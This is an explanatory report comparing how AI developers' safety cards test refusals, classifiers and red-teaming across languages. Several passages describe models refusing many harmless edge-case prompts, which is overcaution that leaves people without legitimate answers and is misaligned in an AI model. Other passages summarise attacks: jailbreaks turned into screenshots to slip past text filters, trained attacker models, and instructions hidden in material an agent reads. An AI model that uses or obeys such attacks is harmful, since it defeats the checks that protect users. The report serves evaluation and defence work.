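### Comparing one card with the next

Anthropic regularly revises the test, which could explain much of the apparent decline in API scores across the four rows above, from about 98% to under 95%. Mythos Preview scored 97.84% in its own card and 97.23% in the card for Opus 4.8, after the grader changed. Opus 4.8 scored 97.98% in its own card and 97.46% in the card for Opus 5. Fable 5's score on claude.ai instead rose, from 98.51% in July to 99.54% in September.

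These revisions of half a point to one point are as large as the spread between languages for Mythos Preview. Tracking Korean results over time would therefore require Anthropic to run old and new models on the same version of the test and publish the Korean scores for both.

Comparisons within a single card are more reliable, and they also point to a modest decline on the API. Opus 5 is about one point below Opus 4.8 in the Opus 5 card, and Fable 5.1 is almost two points below Opus 5 in the Fable 5.1 card. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, 2026, had a slightly lower harmless response rate than Opus 5.

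Illegal substances figure heavily in each of these results. They were the weakest subject for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 improved on them by about ten points on the API, but Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 all then did worse. Opus 5 also gave personal numeric targets in some conversations about disordered eating. It is hard to decide where harm reduction ends. A model may try to make drug use less dangerous for someone it assumes will take the drug anyway, but Anthropic counts the answer as harmful if it contains too much practical detail.

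Reasonable people can disagree with that line. Anthropic released its next model on November 9, 2026, under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos is for organisations that have applied for access. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, the blogger thezvi noticed some slippage in the safety scores but was not worried by it. He suspects that in many of the failed cases the model was right and the grading rubric was wrong. Anthropic's example of the injection advice shows how this could happen.

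If he is right, the disputed rubric adds failures that may have little to do with safety, and nobody can tell from a pooled score whether those failures are spread evenly across the seven languages. Advice on safer drug use may also be ordinary public health information in one country and unusual in another. Anthropic applies its policy in every language and doesn't discuss in its cards whether the graders or the policy experts adjust for such differences.

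### OpenAI's statement about English

OpenAI wrote in its 2023 system card for GPT-4 that it had designed, built and tested its safety measures mostly in English and from a US-centred point of view. Most of the model's training data, including the data used to shape its behaviour, was also in English. OpenAI saw some evidence that the protections carried over to other languages, but said it had not tested this robustly. It expected mistakes as a result, such as treating a harmless text from another culture as hateful.

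Anthropic names the languages it tested and leaves readers to work out which ones it didn't, while OpenAI disclosed a gap without listing the languages on either side of it. A Korean customer reading the GPT-4 card in 2023 could learn that the safety measures might work less well in Korean, but not whether OpenAI had tested any harmful requests in Korean.

OpenAI tested GPT-4's capabilities in far more languages than that statement suggests. It used machine translation to put MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, into a range of languages, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, and reported that GPT-4 did well in most of them. In the same publication, OpenAI admitted that it had built its protections mainly for English.

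OpenAI extended its ability tests in later cards. For GPT-4o, in 2024, it measured performance in five African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. For o1, later that year, it had MMLU professionally translated into 14 languages, which avoided the errors that machine translation can introduce. Like Anthropic's exam scores, these results measure ability, so they don't show in which languages OpenAI tests refusals in its current models.

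## Text refusal tests at Google, Meta, xAI and open-weight developers

Google reports a multilingual safety test for its Gemini models but doesn't list the languages or give a score. Meta listed a few languages in which its Llama models had met its safety thresholds, and it discouraged developers from using the models in any others.

### Google's multilingual safety line

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has a table of five automated tests. One row, "Multilingual Safety", gives a result of "+0.2% (non-egregious)" for a "safety policy evaluation across multiple languages". The row does not name the languages. A footnote indicates that the card for the earlier Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the same types of test.

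The policies behind the test cover six subjects: child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, harassment, sexually explicit material, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Google reports the result as a change in percentage points from the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the safety rows, a negative number is an improvement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) later made this explicit by adding "Lower is better" to the table. Gemini 3 Pro therefore did very slightly worse than its predecessor in the multilingual test.

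Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* follows the same format. These are the two text rows from the three cards:

| Model and date of card | Compared with | Text safety | Multilingual safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 |

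Google's +0.2% figure gives the change in multilingual policy violations from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, but not the starting rate. The rate could have risen from 1% to 1.2% or from 20% to 20.2%, and a bank choosing a chatbot for its Hindi-speaking customers would want to know which.

If the score is the share of answers that broke the policies, it can't fall below zero, so a model's rate must have been at least as large as the improvement reported for its successor. On that assumption, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a rate of at least 5.45% in the multilingual test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of at least 10.4% in the main text test. Customers could work out the figure for Gemini 3.5 Flash only in July 2026, when Google published the successor's card, two months after the model's own card.

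The true rates could be lower, because automated graders make mistakes. Google's staff review the flagged answers by hand. For both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash, they concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". Google doesn't say in either model card which languages the reviewers could read.

Gemini 3 Pro improved by more than ten points in the main text test but not at all in the multilingual one. Google doesn't name the main test's language, but it is presumably English, since other languages have a separate row. The improvement may not have carried over to those languages, or the multilingual rate may already have been too low to improve much. By contrast, Gemini 3.6 Flash's multilingual result improved four times as much as its main one.

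Google reports no separate multilingual result for its over-refusal test, "Unjustified-refusals", so a better multilingual safety score could simply reflect greater caution, as seems to have happened with Claude Opus 4.6 in Hindi and Arabic. Gemini 3.6 Flash's refusal rate for acceptable requests was 0.25 points higher than its predecessor's. The results don't show whether these refusals disproportionately affected speakers of languages other than English.

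### Following Gemini from card to card

In the main text test, Google reported drops of 3.1 points in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, 3.9 points in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* and 1.35 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash. These changes can't reliably be added up to track the model family over time because Google, like Anthropic, keeps revising its tests, and it warns that results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

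Google wrote in its summary that Gemini 3.1 Pro "outperforms" Gemini 3 Pro "across both safety and tone", although the new model was marginally worse in both text rows. Differences of a tenth of a point may well be noise, but they are not evidence that text safety improved.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists four new Flash cards between May 19 and September 2, 2026. To avoid repetition, Google refers readers to earlier cards. To find the evaluation approach for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a reader must go from its card to the 3.7 card, then to 3.6, and then to 3.5.

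Google published much more about Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, with a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the length but found the report frustrating because he often couldn't tell what a score meant. He also objected that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. His clearest example was sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The same objection applies to any safety score reported only as a change from an older model, because the developer chooses that model.

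When Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Fortune reported criticism of how little it contained. The names of a dozen languages would have taken up one line, so space can't be the reason for leaving them out.

### xAI's refusal safeguards

xAI combines refusal training with safeguards outside the model. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company describes training the model on demonstrations of correct refusals under its default safety policy. In the API, xAI also puts a fixed passage at the start of the system prompt to remind the model of the policy, and filters inputs for abuse.

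It therefore matters which parts of the system a refusal test includes. Testing Grok with the fixed reminder would measure the model and the reminder together, which is closer to what an API customer gets but is a less direct measure of the model's own training. Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 show how much a system prompt can affect test results.

Each safeguard could also work better in some languages than in others. A model that learned to refuse from English demonstrations may refuse less reliably in Thai. An input filter has to recognise a harmful request in Thai before it can block it. A refusal score in English doesn't measure how well either safeguard works in Thai, and a good Thai score for the whole system wouldn't show which safeguard had worked.

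### Llama's supported languages

Meta releases Llama as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Meta can't later add a filter to those copies or withdraw them, so it has to rely on its licence and its instructions to developers who build products with them.

In 2023, Meta stated that Llama 2 was intended for use in English, that other languages were out of scope, and that its testing had been in English. OpenAI acknowledged a similar limit in its testing of GPT-4 that year but didn't restrict the product to English.

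Meta listed eight supported languages for Llama 3.1, released in July 2024: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Meta had trained the model on text in other languages too, and warned that the model might answer in languages that did not meet the company's thresholds for safety and helpfulness. A language had to pass a test to be listed as supported, but Meta did not state the pass mark in the model card.

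Meta "strongly" discouraged developers from using Llama 3.1 for conversation in other languages without further training and safeguards of their own. The model card put such uses out of scope unless developers adapted the model to the new language, complied with the licence and acceptable use policy, and took responsibility for making the result safe. A company could legally build a Polish chatbot on the model, but Meta's testing would not show that the chatbot was safe in Polish.

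Meta also measured safety in the supported languages, using a violation rate (the share of harmful requests that drew an answer against its policies) and a false refusal rate (its name for the over-refusal rate). *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) describes Meta's results in eight languages for the largest version, Llama 3.1 405B, and competing models. Adding Llama Guard, a safeguard classifier that Meta offers separately, lowered the violation rate. The paper describes the accompanying rise in false refusals as minimal or insignificant.

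Results both with and without the safety classifier are necessary for an open-weight model, because someone who downloads Llama gets only the model and has to install Llama Guard separately to get the safer system. Anthropic and Google can apply their filters for every customer.

With Llama 4, in April 2025, Meta extended the list to 12 languages by adding Arabic, Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese. The training data covered 200 languages, and developers could again adapt the model to languages outside the list at their own responsibility. The Llama 4 card has no refusal scores for individual languages, so outsiders have less evidence for the longer list than for the earlier one.

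### Five models in 24 European languages

Kanepajs and colleagues also ran their own test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2, from the French developer Mistral. These models are now old, but the study is useful because all five received the same requests in the 24 official languages of the European Union. Only six of those languages are on Meta's list for Llama 3.1.

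The researchers took 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from a public dataset, OR-Bench, and translated them with Google Translate. The harmless ones were edge cases that models often refuse by mistake. Another model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the answers into accepted, rejected and unclear.

To find out whether models were less safe in languages with less text online, Kanepajs and colleagues fitted this equation for each model:

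P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁X))

P is the probability that the model accepts a harmful prompt, and X is the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A negative β₁ means the model accepted more harmful prompts in languages with less text in the archive. The p-values, which the researchers adjusted for running several tests, show how easily chance could produce a relationship at least this strong.

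| Model | β₁ | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | −0.19 | Below 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | Below 0.001 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.10 | 0.369 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.10 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +0.06 | 0.369 |

Only Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o were clearly more likely to accept harmful prompts in languages with a smaller share of the web text. If the researchers used natural logarithms, the odds of acceptance rose by about 55% for Mistral Large 2 and 41% for GPT-4o with each tenfold drop in a language's share. For the other three models, the differences could easily be due to chance.

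The result for Llama reflects well on its training, because Meta did not support 18 of the 24 languages. It doesn't prove that Meta's warning was unnecessary. The researchers compared languages by how much web text they have, not by whether Meta supported them, and 100 harmful prompts per language is a small sample. The EU's languages are also a favourable selection, because most have far more text online than, for example, Hausa or Khmer.

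Claude and Gemini may have performed evenly across languages partly because they refused so many prompts. Fitting the same equation to the harmless prompts gives estimated refusal rates of nearly nine in ten for Gemini 1.5 Pro and about seven in ten for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost regardless of language, and no more than about four in ten for GPT-4o. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so these rates would be much lower in ordinary use. Still, models that achieve even results this way turn away some people with legitimate questions. None of the five models declined harmless prompts significantly more often in languages with less text.

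Machine translation adds some error. The researchers checked 19 harmful prompts that had been accepted in Latvian and found that two had lost their harmful meaning in translation. They also checked the grader against the larger GPT-4o and found no significant differences, but did not compare it with human judges.

The test produced 24,000 answers for an estimated $134.54 in API charges, or about half a cent each, and the whole project cost less than $200 in computing. Every developer in this section could afford to run the models for a rough first test like this, though paying people to write prompts and check answers in 24 languages would cost far more.

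### Prompts by native speakers at Cohere

The Canadian developer Cohere has put more work into the prompts themselves. Its research lab, Cohere For AI, builds Aya, a family of multilingual open-weight models. In the lab's policy paper *Translating Safety*, Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues (2024) call it "critical" to report which languages a model covers. They name the eight languages in their own safety dataset, Aya Red Teaming: Arabic, English, Filipino, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish.

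Cohere paid native speakers to write harmful prompts in each language, translate them into English and label the kind of harm. The writers also marked each harm as "global" if people anywhere would recognise it, or "local" if it depends on a particular culture or history. An insult that refers to a regional conflict could be local. A test translated from English would probably miss such prompts, because people writing in English are unlikely to think of them.

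Peppin and colleagues also give a practical reason not to rely on translation. A translated prompt can lose its harmful intent or stop making sense, as happened with the two Latvian prompts. These errors can make a model look less safe than it is when it answers a question that translation has made harmless. They can also make a model look safer than it is when it fails to understand a garbled request that it would have answered in good Latvian.

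In experiments with the dataset, Cohere found that two common training methods substantially reduced harmful answers across languages while maintaining general performance. Training on local harms also helped against global ones. According to Kanepajs and colleagues, Cohere reported results for six of the dataset's eight languages, all high-resource, using the small model Aya 23 8B.

The gap between training and testing is larger for an earlier model, Aya 101. Cohere had a "teacher" model generate refusals to harmful prompts that other researchers had published, used machine translation to extend the set to 101 languages, and trained Aya 101 on it. Human experts judged that this training cut harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 78 to 89% but somewhat lowered the general quality of the model's answers. Peppin and colleagues don't name the languages the experts judged, so the 101 languages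 shouldn't be counted as tested.

Cohere had to make its own test partly because so few were available. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* examined 242 public datasets covering 219 languages. It found only about 25 dataset-language pairs that tested safety or toxicity, nearly all in languages with plenty of digital text. A small developer that relies on public tests will therefore find almost none for low-resource languages.

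DeepSeek tested many more languages by translating its Chinese and English safety questions into 50 languages, as it described in the safety supplement to its September 2025 *Nature* paper on the open-weight model R1. It tested the model with and without the risk controls it uses in its own service. As with Llama Guard, the results without those controls are the relevant ones for people who run the model themselves. A translated test can show that refusals fail badly in a particular language, but it will miss most of what Cohere calls local harm.

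### A short list or a wide claim

Llama 3.1 does very well on the coverage ratio because Meta tested all eight languages it supported in text. Google names 109 languages for Gemini but doesn't name any that its safety test covered. Neither developer lists Polish as a tested language, although both models will answer in Polish.

Because Meta's policy is honest, a company planning a Polish product learns before it starts that it will have to do its own safety work. The same company would find Polish on Gemini's list of supported languages and could reasonably assume that Google had tested it, but would have no way to check.

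But Meta's warning reaches the companies that deploy its models, not their users. It also leaves safety testing to businesses that seldom have the means to do it thoroughly, and some may ignore the warning. Meta can do little about that once it has released the weights.

A broad claim about supported languages is easier to defend for a hosted model. If Google discovers that Gemini handles some requests badly in Polish, it can change the model or its filters for everyone at once. Leaving a language off the list may also leave its speakers with worse products or none. The European test gives this view some support, since neither Claude nor Gemini was clearly less safe in languages with less text, but the results for GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 are a reason not to assume the same of every model.

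The short list is the better policy for open-weight models if the developer publishes the results behind it, as Meta did for Llama 3.1. Developers of hosted models don't need to choose between a short list and a long one. Google could keep all 109 languages and mark the ones in its multilingual safety test by adding a column to its documentation's table, which already has a row for each language.

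## Long conversations, red teaming and dangerous-capability tests

The seven languages Anthropic names for Claude Opus 5 apply only to tests in which the model answers a single request. Anthropic also tested the model in long conversations, had outside firms attack its safeguards, and measured how much it could contribute to biological weapons and cyberattacks. It names no language for any of these tests. The table compares some of them with the main single-request test. Where Anthropic reports results for the API and claude.ai separately, the table uses the API results.

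| Test | Size | Result for Opus 5 | Languages named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | 16 policy areas | 96.34% harmless | Seven |
| Long conversations on suicide and self-harm | No figure | 69% appropriate throughout | None |
| Long conversations on child safety | No figure | 86% appropriate throughout | None |
| Long conversations on elections | 120 conversations | 91% appropriate throughout | None |
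| Single harmful requests on elections | 300 prompts | 100% harmless | None |
| Questions on social bias | No figure | 81.6% correct where the text gives the answer | None |
| Harmful requests to a coding agent | 61 prompts, ten times each | 89.00% refused | None |
| Harmful tasks on a computer | 112 tasks | 93.75% refused | None |
| Virology questions with images | No figure | 0.59, against 0.221 for experts | None |
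| Outside attacks on the cyber safeguards | About 116 hours, plus automated attempts | Attackers completed one task | None |

### Long conversations

Claude Opus 4.6 played the user in the long-conversation tests. Anthropic grades each conversation against a rubric specific to its subject, so a score on child safety can't be compared with one on elections. The captions for these results don't include the phrase "all tested languages", which Anthropic uses for single requests on child safety and self-harm.

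The missing information matters more for long conversations because they are harder for the model. On suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 gave harmless answers to 99.28% of single requests on the API, but behaved appropriately throughout only 69% of long conversations. On child safety, the figures were 100% and 86%. Some of the difference arises because one bad reply fails a whole conversation, but the single-request tests still miss many failures.

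With the claude.ai system prompt, the long-conversation scores rose to 90% on self-harm and 99% on child safety. Anthropic also uses that prompt to direct people with eating disorders to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, an American charity. Someone in South Korea or France needs a different number, and a test in Korean or French would show whether Claude gives one.

The self-harm test also seems to be small. If p is the score and m is its margin of error, both as fractions, an ordinary 95% interval implies roughly this many independent conversations:

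n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

The election test can be used to check this formula because Anthropic reports its size, which is 12 scenarios run ten times each, or 120 conversations. Opus 5 scored 91% on claude.ai with a margin of 5 points, from which the formula estimates 126 conversations. For suicide and self-harm, the formula gives about 100 conversations on the API and 43 on claude.ai. If the 100 were split evenly across seven languages, each language would have about 14, and a score from 14 conversations has a margin of about 24 points. Anthropic would need a much larger set to publish a useful score for Korean.

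Generating conversations in other languages would be easy, because a model that plays the user in English can play the same person in Korean, but reading them is harder. Anthropic's policy experts review transcripts on each subject, and for disordered eating this review is the entire long-conversation test, with no score. Such a test can cover only the languages the experts read, unless they rely on translation.

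OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, also with simulated users. OpenAI counts the share of the model's replies that comply with its policies, while Anthropic counts whole conversations. If a model gives ten replies and one is harmful, it scores 90% by OpenAI's method and fails by Anthropic's, so the two companies' figures aren't comparable. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, on all three subjects. Its description of the tests doesn't name a language.

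OpenAI takes its main safety benchmarks from difficult real-world conversations. ChatGPT has menus in 60 languages, so the conversations are probably not all in English, but OpenAI's description of them doesn't include a breakdown by language. OpenAI could produce one by running language-detection software over the prompts.

### Bias and elections

Stereotypes and elections differ from country to country, so a bias or election test must be designed for a particular country as well as a language. Anthropic tests social bias with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which presents a short scene and asks about the people in it. In one example, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old meet at a book club, and the model is asked who was forgetful. When the text doesn't give the answer, the correct reply is "unknown", and Opus 5 got 100% of those questions right.

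The examples Anthropic prints are in English, but it doesn't state the language of the full set. One example involves a family on welfare that skips a parent–teacher conference. Translating such questions into Hindi would show whether the model handles the same stereotypes in Hindi, but would not add questions about caste.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes a testing exercise in Singapore in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). IMDA, a Singapore government agency, brought together more than 350 people from nine Asian countries to test models for stereotypes in regional languages. Participants elicited more than 1,000 stereotypes, including geographic, ethnic and gender biases specific to particular communities.

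Anthropic tests political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with the two prompts in each pair taking opposite sides. It has published this test, so readers can check which language it uses and which countries' politics it covers. Its election test has 300 harmful and 300 acceptable single requests based on patterns in real use, but Anthropic doesn't name the languages or countries, and readers can't look them up. Opus 5 declined all the harmful requests, though a model that recognises a false claim about voting in Ohio may still miss one about voting in Bihar.

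### Red teamers and automated attackers

Three outside firms tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using Opus 5 for cyberattacks. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the set tasks, with an approach that Anthropic doesn't expect to transfer easily to others. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 150 attempts at each task and also completed none.

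The two teams' 116 hours of testing are a useful measure of effort, but Anthropic doesn't give the testers' languages or countries. If the teams had split those hours evenly among the ten languages in the Claude app's menus, each language would have had less than 12 hours. If they worked only in English, their results are good evidence only about English. Anthropic also hires workers through data platforms for adversarial testing and holds the platforms to its standards "regardless of location", but it doesn't list the locations.

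OpenAI relies heavily on attacker models, which it trains to get round another model's safeguards. Half the prompts in its fixed tests come from an attacker that it kept out of Astra's training, so that Astra could not have learned that attacker's habits. This is a good test of whether the defences work against unfamiliar methods, but if both attackers write in English, it provides no evidence about unfamiliar languages.

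In OpenAI's long-conversation attacks, Astra passes at n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. If the attempts were independent, a model that withstood each with probability q would score qⁿ, so a model that withstood 99% of single attempts would withstand all of 100 attempts only 37% of the time. This is a suitably strict test of resistance to repeated attacks, but it is an equally strict test across languages only if the attempts include several languages.

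Agents face a related problem because they read text that the user didn't write. An agent that books a hotel in Osaka for an English speaker, for example, may read more Japanese than English. Both companies use tests from Gray Swan in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. With 15 attempts, an attacker had an estimated 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 in Anthropic's version and 8.5% against Astra in OpenAI's, which uses a larger set of attacks. Neither company names the language of the hidden instructions.

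### Biological, chemical and cyber capabilities

For biological weapons, Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 5, because it judged the model no more capable than Claude Mythos 5. It did no expert red teaming and no uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. For chemical weapons, Anthropic did no dedicated red teaming and relied on monitoring and on classifiers that block the most dangerous content.

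In two of these tests, Opus 5 made predictions about RNA sequences or the protein shells of viruses. Most of the input is biological data, so the language of the instructions probably makes little difference. Language probably matters more in the virology questions and the longer planning tasks, which are closer to ordinary prose. For the RNA test, Anthropic compared the model with 57 people from the US job market, one of the few details in its biology chapter that point to a particular country.

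OpenAI used four tests to decide whether Astra could help a novice create a known biological threat. The tests have 646 questions in total, on laboratory methods and troubleshooting. OpenAI reports the number of questions in each test, the qualifications of the people who wrote many of the questions, and the scores of human experts. It had 19 scientists with PhDs answer one test and 12 answer another. It doesn't say what language the tests are in, though all four are very probably in English. Astra exceeded OpenAI's threshold on three of them, and OpenAI treats the model as having "High" biological and chemical capability.

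In many cyber tests, a program checks whether the model's attack works. For instance, Opus 5 produced a full working attack in 131 of 250 trials on an old version of Firefox's code. That result doesn't depend on how well the model writes in a language such as Hindi. Language could matter more in CyScenarioBench, which simulates whole operations, including employees with varying awareness of security. Opus 5 solved 33.7% of the benchmark's challenges, but Anthropic doesn't say what language the simulated employees use.

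The influence-campaign test depends most directly on language. Anthropic had a version of Opus 5 with reduced safety training run two simulated social media campaigns, one to discourage voting and one to deepen social divisions. Its median scores on the hardest level were 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32. The normal version of Opus 5 refused both tasks. The second campaign called for messages adapted to the audience's culture, but Anthropic doesn't name the audience's country or language. A campaign in fluent English is poor evidence of how persuasive the model would be in Tagalog, or of how many errors a Filipino reader would notice.

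The multilingual row in Google's Gemini model cards covers only content policies, so it doesn't show which languages Google used in its weapons or cyber tests.

### Alignment audits

Anthropic's alignment assessment looks for unwanted behaviour such as deceiving users, helping with misuse or getting round restrictions. For Opus 5, the company generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, had experts read hundreds of them, and used AI models to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from Opus 5's training. Anthropic names no language in its overview of this work.

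Employees who tried early versions of Opus 5 complained of occasional "glitchy" passages, in which the model often switched languages for a while. Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions and point out omissions. Mythos 5 found two main omissions, neither related to the audit's languages: how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, and how often it makes confident claims and later retracts them.

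OpenAI tested Astra on 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that the results are more informative about internal use than external use, because the traffic differs. Language is probably one difference, since engineers at an American company presumably write to the model mostly in English.

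### Why tests for weapons and cyberattacks are mostly in English

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that tests and public benchmarks for advanced cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are "especially concentrated in English". The Forum gives no count, but its members develop and run many of these tests privately, so it can judge this better than most outsiders.

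The Forum lists several obstacles to producing versions in other languages, though it doesn't claim that they caused the concentration. Writing or grading a biology test in Korean, for example, requires both native fluency and expertise in biology, and few people have both. Suitable material in other languages is also scarce or hard to obtain.

US export controls on military and dual-use technology can also restrict who may see the test questions, so a developer may need legal advice before sending them to a specialist abroad. If the questions contain details that would help an attacker, each translator, translation service or annotation platform that handles them adds to the risk of a dangerous leak.

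These are good reasons for caution with weapons tests, but they do not explain why Anthropic names no language for its conversations about self-harm or elections. Any developer could still state that a test was in English.

### Whether English is enough for capability tests

Testing dangerous capabilities only in English can be justified because these tests are meant to find the most a model can do. If English is the model's best language, a test in Hindi would give a lower score. In Anthropic's exam results, all four models scored lower in Hindi than in English, which fits this assumption.

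Developers also try to prevent refusals from hiding a model's ability. Anthropic tests several versions of the model for biological risks, including one without safety training, and reports the highest score. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it calculates an upper bound. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90.00%, equivalent to 16 more correct answers. If a model refuses more often in one language than in another, these methods remove much of the effect on its scores.

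The Forum replies that relevant technical knowledge also exists in literature and communities that use other languages. An English-only test may therefore understate what a model can provide. How much this matters depends on how well models transfer knowledge between languages. A model that learned a fact from a Russian paper may well be able to state it in English if asked, but test writers who read only English are unlikely to know to ask about it.

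The Forum also argues that tests should measure uplift, meaning how much more people can achieve with the model than without it. Someone who reads a language with little technical material online may gain more from the same answer than an English speaker with a search engine. The Forum therefore wants researchers to measure what people can find by searching the web in each language. An answer that seems low-risk in one country may also be more dangerous in another with fewer controls on access to biological materials.

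English is therefore a sensible first choice for measuring a model's maximum ability, especially when the task is mostly code or genetic sequences, but a weaker one for measuring how much the model helps a particular group of people. Anthropic's threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, for example, concerns people with basic technical training, who may be less comfortable in English than leading scientists are.

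### Why safeguard classifiers need tests in more languages

The highest score across languages is the one that matters for a model's ability, but a safeguard classifier has to work in every language that the model handles well, so its lowest score across those languages matters.

Suppose a model can complete 80% of a set of harmful tasks in English and 72% in a second language. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests in English and 80% in the second language. If the classifier's misses are unrelated to the model's ability, the share of requests that get useful help is:

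- English: 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.8%
- Second language: 0.72 × 0.20 = 14.4%

The figures in this example are invented. An English-only capability test would correctly measure the model's maximum of 80%. An English-only classifier test would show that 1% of harmful requests get past the classifier, although 20% get past it in the second language. This holds whether the model's technical knowledge came from sources in English or another language.

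For Opus 5, Anthropic uses a two-stage system against cyber misuse. A small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity in all conversations and passes suspicious ones to a separate language model, which helps determine whether to block them. Anthropic reports that the system catches nearly as many harmful requests as the one for Claude Fable 5. It describes the test examples by type of cyber activity and names no languages. Anthropic also used samples of real traffic to measure how often the system blocks legitimate security work. These samples probably include several languages, in unknown proportions.

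A probe might plausibly work better across languages than a keyword filter, because it uses the model's internal activity instead of the text. A test in a few languages would show whether it does.

Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to give significant help with known biological or chemical weapons, and relies on real-time classifiers, among other protections, to keep the risk low. It gives no detection rate for these classifiers in any language in the biology chapter, and refers readers to its latest Risk Report for the reasoning behind its judgement.

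OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers it uses in production, and notes that the tests measure only one layer of protection. Even a full list of the languages tested would therefore not show which languages the classifiers work in. OpenAI also has a monitor that checks for misbehaviour by the model itself whenever customers' agents use tools. OpenAI breaks down the results of its standard monitoring tests by type of task and by the length of the model's reasoning, but not by language.

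The Forum reports emerging evidence that safety can be weaker outside English, but says it is unclear whether the model, the classifiers or both are responsible. It therefore recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. It also suggests covering more languages in adversarial testing than in ordinary capability tests, because an attacker can choose a language that few customers use.

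Multilingual weapons tests are easier to run for classifiers. A biology test in Korean needs an expert who can judge whether an answer would work in a laboratory. For a classifier test, the developer already knows that the original request is harmful, and only has to check that the translation kept its meaning and whether the system blocked it. The developer could translate the requests with its own model, without sending them to an outside service. Fluent speakers could then check a sample of the translations under the same security rules as the English version.

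## Images, documents and screens as inputs

OpenAI and Google report safety scores for image inputs. Anthropic reports how well Claude resists instructions hidden on a screen, but gives no score for harmful images that users send. None of the three companies says which languages these tests cover. So none reports testing inputs such as a photo of a letter written in Korean, which all three accept.

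### How a picture can carry harm

Some pictures are harmful in themselves, such as photos of child abuse. Others contain written instructions, such as a screenshot of a request that the model would refuse if someone typed it. A photo of a stranger can lead to harm if the model identifies the person. A picture can also change the meaning of innocent text. For example, the question "Can I take all of these?" is alarming when it comes with a photo of a pile of pills.

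OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that when the company made image input widely available in GPT-4, it turned a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots, because a filter that searches typed text can't detect words in an image. OpenAI also ran uploaded images through text-recognition software and checked the extracted text for harmful content. With these and other protections in place, the system refused every prompt in a set of harmful requests shown as screenshots.

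To test combinations of text and images, OpenAI took harmful prompts from its GPT-4 tests and replaced up to two words in each with images, such as a knife for "kill". After training on examples made the same way, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. To test whether the model would identify people, OpenAI used photos of celebrities, members of the US Congress and its own employees, and the model refused more than 98% of the time.

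Testing with harmful pictures was less systematic. Outside testers showed the model hate symbols, with mixed results. For instance, it knew the historical meaning of the Templar Cross but not that American hate groups had adopted it. It could also write songs or poems praising a hate group if the user showed a picture without naming the group.

OpenAI does not name the language of any of these tests, though its published example prompts are in English. It did write that improving performance in its global users' languages was "increasingly critical".

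The table compares these tests with two cards from 2026. The 2026 entries come from the cards' sections on harmful requests, images and agents.

| How the harm enters | GPT-4V, 2023 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Claude Opus 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture is harmful in itself | Hate symbols; detection of explicit uploads | No separate result | No result |
| The picture carries instructions | Jailbreaks as screenshots | Hidden instructions during computer use | Hidden instructions during computer and browser use |
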